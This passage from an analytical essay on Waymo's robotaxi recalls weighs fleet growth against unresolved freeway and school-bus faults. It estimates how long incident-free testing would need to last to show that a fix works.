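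### Adding cars before a fix is proven

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a headline linked in Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. That is about 4.5 times the fleet it recalled in November 2026. Because the number of incidents is the rate times exposure, Waymo would have to cut its rate of any given fault by 78% to keep the number of incidents constant. If the larger fleet had the same fault and each car used freeways as much, the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November would become about 49 over the same length of time.

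Growth can also help. Once Waymo has a fix that works, the company can install it in every car within weeks, whereas each human driver in Austin must learn separately to stop for school buses. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations sooner. Hogan expects driverless cars to learn the social side of driving, such as obeying a police officer's hand signals, one situation and one recall at a time. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall over cars that failed to stay stopped for such signals, and it had already updated their software.

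If driverless cars are much safer than people overall, delaying them could lead to more deaths, so a single unresolved fault is a weak reason to halt all growth and a better reason to limit growth where the fault occurs. Waymo could add cars on city streets while keeping them off freeways, or expand first in places where school districts have cameras that would reveal another violation. The fleet more than doubled between the first school-bus inquiry and the query into whether the fix had worked, and Waymo did not have to pass any public test in between.

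Such a test could take months rather than years. At the autumn's rate of 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, a fleet of the same size would need about 110 incident-free days on freeways to show, with 95% confidence, that a remedy had cut the rate by 90%. The incidents in the November recall began about 98 days after Waymo returned to freeways in June, so a company that waited 110 days before adding freeway cars would have seen them before it expanded. If it had returned only half the fleet to freeways to limit the danger, it would have needed about 220 days for the same evidence.
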